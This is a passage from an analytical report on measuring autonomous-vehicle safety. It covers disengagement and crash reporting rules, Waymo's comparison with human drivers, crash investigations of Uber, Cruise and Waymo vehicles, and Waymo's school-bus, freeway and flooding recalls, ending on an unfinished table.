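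The third step is needed because the recorded traffic was reacting to the human driver. If the human driver sped up where the simulated car slowed down, a following vehicle might appear to drive into the simulated car, even though a real driver would have braked.

Fewer than 0.1% of the takeovers, 27 in all, led to contact in simulation. The cars also had 20 actual contacts, including one in a further 65,000 miles of driverless operation. If the simulations are right, the operators reduced contacts from 47 to 20, so the crash record of a car with a test driver substantially understates how often the system would hit something, or be hit, on its own. None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause life-threatening injuries, although in eight of them airbags deployed or would have been expected to.

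The simulations also show the type of failure in more detail than a typical disengagement entry does. In four cases, the Waymo car slowed for a right turn and another driver tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time. In the simulations, the Waymo car made the turn and the two vehicles collided.

The 99.9% figure doesn't apply to California's reports, because Schwall and colleagues counted every takeover, whatever the reason, and California's definition of a disengagement is narrower. If 27 contacts are less than 0.1% of takeovers, there were more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. In California that year, Waymo reported one disengagement per 13,219 miles. The roads were different, but the difference in definition probably explains most of this nearly sixtyfold gap.

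Schwall and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. Their models give each road user a single response, while a real driver might be distracted at the critical moment, so the simulations might include some contacts that would not have happened and miss others that would have. Waymo's models are also proprietary, which makes the results hard for others to check. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) concludes that neither simulation nor actual driving alone can show that a system is ready.

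Even so, simulated contacts per mile are much closer to a benchmark's collision cost than a raw count of takeovers is. They are probably the most useful figure a company could publish from its disengagement data.

### Disengagement rates and crashes

Waymo and Cruise reported almost the same disengagement rate for 2019. Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* gives one disengagement per 13,219 miles for Waymo and one per 12,221 for Cruise. But Song and colleagues calculated that from 2015 to 2019, Waymo had 15 crashes per million test miles and Cruise had 67.

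This comparison shows that two companies can look equally good by one measure and very different by the other. It doesn't show that Cruise's system was four times as dangerous, because the crash rates cover five years instead of one, and Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, while Waymo tested mainly in Santa Clara County. Also, in 92% of the crashes across all companies, another road user hit the automated car.

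Cruise's disengagement rate then improved rapidly, to one per 28,520 miles in 2020 and about one per 96,000 in 2022, when the company reported nine disengagements in some 863,000 miles. In the next reporting year it drove 63% of California's driverless test miles, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024). Near the end of that year, in October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a crash, and the company lost its permit to operate without a driver and never regained it. The low rate of takeovers by test drivers was not evidence of what a car would do after a collision with nobody at the wheel. The crash doesn't refute the rate, though, since even a good system may have a terrible accident.

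No published study appears to correlate companies' disengagement rates with their crash rates. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found a strong correlation between accidents and autonomous miles, but that mostly reflects the greater chance of an accident when cars drive more. Disengagements also accumulate with mileage, so total accidents and total disengagements would rise together even if their rates were unrelated.

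Studies of individual crashes suggest that the link between disengagements and crashes is weak. Of the 168 crashes that Song and colleagues examined, 127 involved no disengagement. In the other 41, the most common reasons for the takeover were the operator's precaution (19) and a reckless road user (16). None of the reasons was a fault in perception, hardware or software, although such faults are prominent in the disengagement reports.

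Some researchers still convert disengagement rates into accident rates. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats a Waymo rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles as equivalent to one potential accident per 750,000 to 3 million miles. This implies that 2% to 8% of disengagements would have ended in an accident if the driver had not intervened. The California reports don't contain the data needed to estimate that share. An earlier study cited by Song and colleagues found one crash per 178 disengagements, or 0.6%, but the drivers in those cases had already intervened, so the figure doesn't show how many crashes would have happened without them.

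### What replaced the reports

The rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 replace disengagements with several narrower measures. The most precise is the braking event, which has to meet all of these conditions:

- The car is in autonomous mode on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.
- It brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least 0.5 seconds.
- The braking reduces its speed by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour.

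Braking at 5 metres per second squared for half a second reduces a car's speed by only 2.5 metres per second, so the car has to brake slightly harder or longer than the second condition alone requires. The company must also report the location, the type of object that triggered the braking and the reduction in speed.

The table summarises the new measures, based on the reporting duties in the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies must also file crash reports under every type of permit.

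| Measure | What counts | Where it applies | Could a simulator compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking events | Hard braking, as defined above | All testing, but not deployment | Yes, from the car's speed and the speed limit |
| System failures | A malfunction that leads a person in the car to take over | Testing with a driver, and deployed cars that need a person ready to take over | Only for faults that the designers insert |
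| Vehicle immobilizations | A driverless car stops in an active lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it | Driverless testing and deployment | The stop, but not the need for rescue unless it models remote assistance |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven | All testing and deployment | Yes, for simulated miles |
| Police notices of noncompliance | An officer observes an alleged traffic violation | All testing and deployment | The violation, if the simulator includes the traffic rule, but not whether an officer sees it |

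Braking events are the easiest to add to a benchmark. The MetaDrive tasks described earlier add no cost for hard braking, but a program could count it from the speeds that the simulator already calculates, provided that the roads have speed limits. The count would need careful interpretation, because braking hard for a child who runs into the road is good driving. A policy could also lower the count by failing to brake when it should, so the count is only meaningful alongside the number of collisions.

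The new measures also have gaps. They don't cover hard braking in deployed service or on streets with lower speed limits. They also no longer seem to require a report when a test driver takes over because a working system has made a poor decision, since the rule on system failures applies only to malfunctions.

As worded, the rule's definition of immobilization also excludes a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on, perhaps after advice from a remote assistant. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The Assembly gives this event as an example of immobilization, although the cars eventually completed their trips.

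Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The department doesn't appear to have published any of the data by early December. It barred Waymo's cars from state freeways in November (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). At the time, the public had no figures on system failures or immobilizations with which to judge that decision.

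## What crash records and crash investigations show

Crash reports come from every state and cover deployed service, which California's disengagement reports left out. They don't include the miles driven, so comparing companies' crash totals requires mileage data from another source.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA has required these reports since 2021 under the standing general order described earlier. The current version took effect in June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash on a public road in which the ADS was in use, if the crash led to any of the following:

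- a death
- a trip to hospital for treatment, for anyone involved
- contact between any of the vehicles and a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployment in any of the vehicles
- the towing of any of the vehicles

A company reports milder crashes monthly if the expected property damage is above $1,000. Below that amount, it reports a crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. Even without contact, NHTSA treats a car as involved in a crash if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others.

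The first versions of the order covered any contact. Under the current version, nobody has to report it if a human driver bumps a stopped robotaxi and does $500 of damage, but if the robotaxi bumps the other car, its operator must report the crash. The share of reported crashes in which the ADS vehicle hit the other one could therefore have risen in mid-2025 even if the cars drove as before.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. These are the items someone would most need to turn a crash into a test. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some narratives were missing altogether.

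The companies also write the narratives themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to determine from the narratives which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded areas of contact indicated that the ADS car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed the crashes. The narratives for at least 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment also didn't mention the deployment.

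### From reports to a rate

In a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Several companies can file on the same crash, and one company can file several updates, so these records described only 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human driver at the controls or weren't really crashes, such as contact with the arm of a parking gate. Of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 to the police. For every ten records, there was therefore fewer than one crash comparable with those in police data on human drivers.

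Even an accurate count of crashes can mislead if it ignores how far the cars drove. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 such crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but they drove so much further in 2024 that the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles in five areas through June 2026, meaning miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle. It compares its crashes there with a human benchmark. The rates below are per million miles, with Waymo's first and the benchmark's second.

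| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | Any reported injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 1.32 | 0.56 / 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 1.93 | 0.67 / 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.28 / 1.23 | 0.86 / 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 2.32 | 0.52 / 3.25 |
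| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 2.77 | 0.81 / 6.44 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 1.61 | 0.67 / 3.77 |

Overall, Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer in each of the other two categories, regardless of fault. The 95% figure implies three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Reclassifying one more crash as serious would raise Waymo's rate by a third.

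The benchmark takes four steps:

1. Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where the service runs. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count the vehicles in those crashes, not the crashes themselves.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most.
4. For the any-injury rate only, they add an estimate of the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

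The second step prevents the common mistake of comparing Waymo's crash rate with the number of human crashes per mile instead of the number of crashed vehicles per mile. A crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human data, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash figure overstates Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers' by roughly 70%. The fourth step changes the result less. Without it, the any-injury benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%.

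When Waymo compares its crashes with police data, it leaves out those in which its car made no contact, because police data don't count vehicles that made no contact either. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars collide behind it, the crash may appear in the federal reports but not in the comparison.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the method. It covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with an injury was 96% lower than the human benchmark. Waymo's later data show the same reduction over almost five times the distance.

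| Type of crash with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
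| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% for the human benchmark. Waymo has nearly eliminated the types of crash that a driver can most easily prevent alone, and the remaining crashes are mostly the type that the driver behind has the best chance of preventing.

### How well the comparison holds up

The IIHS study is the most useful check because its researchers chose their own method. They found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below human drivers' over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figure.

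The results for individual cities agree less well. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's overall crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The human benchmarks explain much of the difference in San Francisco. Without Waymo's correction for unreported injuries, the two benchmarks for injury crashes are almost identical in Phoenix (both 1.33 per million miles) and Los Angeles (1.69 and 1.73). In San Francisco, Waymo's is 4.56 and the IIHS's is 1.27.

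The two human benchmarks for San Francisco probably differ because of geography. Teoh and colleagues' IIHS benchmark covers the whole urbanized area, including suburbs, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's current San Francisco injury rate is 90% lower than the human rate under its own benchmark, but would be 47% lower under the IIHS benchmark. The 47% figure probably understates the difference, because Waymo's count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. Waymo's weighting better matches where its cars drive, but the San Francisco result depends heavily on it.

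A more serious objection is that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of driverless crashes had nobody inside. Jang compared crashes above a minimum severity and found that someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars, 44% of those in which the driverless car had passengers, and 66% of those involving human drivers. By this estimate, empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. Teoh and colleagues reply that having fewer people exposed to injury may be a real benefit to the public, although extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel it. That is a fair defence of the service, but it doesn't show that the cars drive well.

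The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo responds that the comparison measures the effect of replacing driving as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The comparison also can't adjust for the time of day. This may put Waymo at a disadvantage, since crash rates are generally higher late at night and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS sample happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

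Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, says in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) that the consistency across cities helps support the conclusions. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the same kinds of streets is strong, but the exact percentage reduction is much less certain, particularly for a single city.

### Operators without a published rate

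No other American operator publishes enough mileage data for the same calculation. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, of which 10 were possibly police-reportable. Those 10 could be a good record or a poor one, depending on how many miles Zoox drove.

Tesla's record is even harder to interpret because the company offers two kinds of automation. Barmann (2026), in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*, reports that a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old pedestrian in October, reportedly while in "Full Self-Driving" mode. In customers' cars, that feature has been driver assistance, not an ADS, so the death isn't evidence about Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025. No published study appears to give a crash rate for that service. The IIHS sample and the human data that Jang uses both end before it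 started. NHTSA says companies have sometimes filed driver-assistance crashes as ADS crashes and vice versa, so totals for either category need checking.

The federal order applies only to roads in the United States. Baidu, for example, files no reports under it for its robotaxis in China. No comparable public database of individual crashes appears to exist for those cars, so claims about their safety rest mostly on what the company chooses to publish.

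### Four crashes, step by step

Crash rates don't show which part of a system failed. The best sources for that are investigators who have had access to video and the car's logs.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

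| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switched her label between "vehicle" and "other", then changed it to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other" again, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Recognised that she was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent, then waited one second |
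| 0.2 | Began to slow gently and sounded an alert |

The car first detected her from about 110 metres away. At 44 mph, hard braking would have stopped it in less than 30 metres, so it detected her early enough, even though it labelled her wrongly. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second wait to prevent needless braking for false alarms. The test operator, whose job was to catch such failures, was looking at a phone.

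In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to analyse the car's data, found that the automated driving system had detected the woman before the first collision but braked only just before the car hit her at about 19 mph. The car then stopped, but its collision software misclassified the impact as a hit from the side, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. The car moved off with the woman underneath, reached nearly 8 mph and stopped after 20 feet, when it detected a problem with its wheel speeds.

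The car pulled over, a sensible response to a minor side impact, because it failed to recognise what had happened. A benchmark that ends the episode at first contact would miss the dragging, which did much of the harm. The case also exposed a weakness in the reporting system, as Cruise's first federal report left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. According to Teoh and colleagues, the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

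In January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings, based partly on video. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front, into the Waymo's path. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph.

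According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo says its system detected the child and slowed the car. The car hit her at under 6 mph, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). She had minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The response after the impact seems to have worked in this case.

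The dispute is about whether the car should have slowed down before the child appeared. EVMagz reports Waymo's estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference matters because the car has less than a fifth as much energy at 6 mph as at 14 mph. But the estimate covers only how quickly a driver would brake after seeing the child. A careful person might already have slowed down because of the school, the queue and the other children. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution.

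The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding just before the crash. That is plausible but not established, because the car had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

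The most serious recent case, in Dallas in August 2026, began much like the Cruise crash. A man died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports from information released by the company and the police that the Waymo was empty and had slowed down beforehand. No independent reconstruction of what the software detected or predicted appears to be public. The death isn't in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which stops in June and doesn't include Dallas.

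A month earlier, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and pushed the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, according to the company's federal filing, which The Machine Record copied in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The cyclist was seriously hurt. Secondary contact like this recurs, so a test of it should run long enough to show whether the car stays where it is.

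### Who hits whom, and what a cost should count

When a driverless Waymo crashes, the other road user usually hits it, as in California's test crashes. Teoh and colleagues classified the 64 possibly police-reportable crashes of Waymo's driverless cars. The Waymo was the striking vehicle in 11 of them. It was the main contributor to 5 crashes and may have been the main contributor to another 5.

Rear-end crashes show the pattern most clearly. In those involving two vehicles, Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Their rate of hitting the vehicle in front was 91% below the human rate. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40% below the human rate, but that difference could be due to chance. Across all operators, Jang finds that driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the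 ratio is one to one.

Jang's method assumes that the number of times a car gets hit reflects how much it drives. A car that brakes abruptly would be hit from behind more often, which would make it look safer than it is. Jang looked for signs of this and found none. ADS cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars.

If every contact has a cost of 1, the total does not show this division. If an engineer halved the number of crashes to which the Waymo contributed or may have contributed, from 10 to 5, the total would fall from 64 to 59, or by 8%, which is easy to mistake for luck. The total could fall just as much because other drivers paid more attention.

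A collision cost can also penalise good driving. In Denver, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and was cited for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Training on this cost alone would give a policy an incentive not to yield. Severity also doesn't identify the crashes that a better policy could have prevented. According to The Machine Record's copy of a filing from Scottsdale, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver was seriously injured.

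A benchmark should also include crashes in which another vehicle hits the driverless car, because the driverless car can contribute to them. In the front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly police-reportable, the ADS car was the striking vehicle in about 6% but the likely main contributor in 13%. A more useful benchmark would count the contacts that the policy initiates separately from those that others initiate, and record the impact speed for both. The second count is informative only if the simulated drivers are sometimes inattentive. MetaDrive's rule-following drivers are not, so the most common type of Waymo injury crash should be rarer in MetaDrive than on the road.

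## What recalls and permit orders show

Crash records don't capture dangerous driving that causes no crash, and a car can drive that way for months. Since September 2025, Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes while their crash rate stayed low. The public knows about most of this from recall filings and regulators' orders and investigations.

### What a recall report contains

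A recall filing, known as a Part 573 report, describes the defect, the events that led to the recall, and the remedy. A recall doesn't require a crash. The description of the defect is especially useful for designing tests because it often gives both the situation and the car's wrong response to it. Companies can keep the equivalent part of a crash report confidential.

Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, sometimes long before it files a recall. In May 2025, it submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* to NHTSA, covering 1,212 cars with software older than a November 2024 release.

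A company writes its own recall reports and decides how much to explain. In its filings on school buses, freeway construction and flooded roads, Waymo left blank the field for the cause of the defect, although it explained the school-bus problem elsewhere on the form. The vehicle count includes every car that had the defective system, whether or not the defect affected its driving. The number of recalls does not measure safety either, because a company that files readily will have more recalls than one that corrects similar faults without filing.

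### School buses: a new release and an old rule

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off. Prompted by a media report, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

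Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The failure developed as follows:

1. The system already had features to keep it from obstructing priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September.
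3. With the new predictions, a car that was yielding to a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The car responded correctly to the bus at first, but then gave priority to the wrong rule. Keeping out of a bus's way is sensible in ordinary traffic, and Waymo says the feature hadn't caused this behaviour before the August release. A test of the new prediction software by itself could have shown an improvement and still missed the problem. Waymo would have had to test the whole system near a stopped school bus to find it.

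Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a safety committee approved a software fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions. It decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, and on 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

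On 24 November, before Waymo filed the recall, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask whether the company had a software fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it. Her letter may not have prompted the filing, but Waymo had finished updating its cars a week before she wrote, without filing a recall.

Lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo on 20 November that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school.

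Five of the 19 incidents happened after a letter of 5 November in which, according to the district, Waymo assured it that software updates were in place. According to Waymo's chronology, installation began that day and finished on 17 November. Some of the five cars may therefore still have had the old software, so these incidents are weak evidence that the fix failed, and later incidents are stronger evidence.

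### School buses after the remedy

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an empty Waymo in Austin that approached a school bus on 12 January 2026, while the bus was picking up students on the other side of the road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

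Nobody was hurt in a crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

The November remedy stopped the car from giving priority to getting out of the way. The sequence of events suggests that the car moved because of the assistant's answer, and if so, the remedy could not have prevented this incident. The car was right to stop and, if it was uncertain, to ask the assistant. A benchmark that tests only a driving policy has no assistant, so it could not reproduce the wrong answer. A more cautious design might have kept the car stationary when the answer conflicted with what its cameras showed, but the NTSB hasn't described how the system interpreted the signals.

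In November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most came after it. The defective release was in broad use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the completed fix and the query. If there were 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 30 in the next 50 weeks, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. The real totals aren't public because NHTSA's summary marks them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the filing,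 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, so there could be more incidents than citations.

It is also unclear how the cars compare with human drivers. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, often enough that Waymo's safety board considered their rate before deciding on the recall. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that Waymo's record at school buses is far worse than that of human drivers. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that the cars encountered. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for that number for each car, but Waymo doesn't appear to have published it.

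### Freeway construction zones

The freeway case is similar but involved more attempted fixes. The table combines the report on Waymo's June recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) with later press accounts, discussed below.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put operational measures in place |
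| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo makes another update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
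| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, 26E086 |

In its June filing, Waymo attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. The first would be a planning problem, in which the car recognises the closure but drives in to avoid something else, and the second would be a perception problem. Waymo says only that the Phoenix cars didn't recognise the closure signs, and it leaves both explanations open for the seven Bay Area cars.

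Reproducing the Bay Area failure would therefore require at least two tests. One would check whether the car identifies the closure. The other would give the car the closure information directly and add a competing hazard, such as a vehicle merging from the side. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that it behaved erratically as it approached a lane merge. That fits the second explanation, but one passenger's impression isn't enough to confirm it.

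The June remedy addressed both faults. Waymo made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. It also changed how it identifies planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that enters one. But the incidents resumed in October. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the new recall notice, which describes the update of 6 November and the three cars that entered coned-off lanes a few days later.

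According to Kelety, the California DMV says three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, uses the recall documents to date three entries to 9 November. These could be separate incidents, but if they involve the same three cars, the date matters because only 9 November falls after the update.

### California's freeway restriction

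The California DMV announced the restriction on 17 November, six days after it took effect. It applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

The department called the driverless operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also described an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

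Waymo then stopped its freeway service everywhere else. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site involved no injuries or collisions.

To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. A company with an excellent average crash record can fail these requirements, because they concern specific situations. The department evidently thought the danger to road workers was serious enough to act before anyone had been hit. A freeway worker behind cones depends on drivers never entering the closed lane, so waiting for crash data would have meant waiting for a worker to be injured or killed.

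### The two recalls of 19 November

Recall 26E086 covers closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet. For now, Waymo prevents the problem by keeping its cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. This suggests that the car stopped following the signal once it lost sight of the officer, which a person would know not to do. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

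Press reports give different vehicle counts for these recalls. Rivers counts 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems and says each recall appears to cover the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871. That report probably repeated the number from the earlier June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving. The increase from 3,871 to 4,488 doesn't mean the defect spread, because the two recalls include different generations of the system and the fleet was expanding.

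### Flooded roads and earlier recalls

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and says the defect is that, on faster roads, the car may slow for such water but not stop.

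As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it recorded the permanent remedy as still under development. The interim measure may well make the service safer, but a car that reached deep water anyway could make the same mistake. A benchmark of the driving policy would give the same score before and after this change, and before and after the decision to leave the freeways.

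The table sets the recent recalls beside some earlier ones from Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. It is a selection, not a complete list.

| Recall | Defect | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
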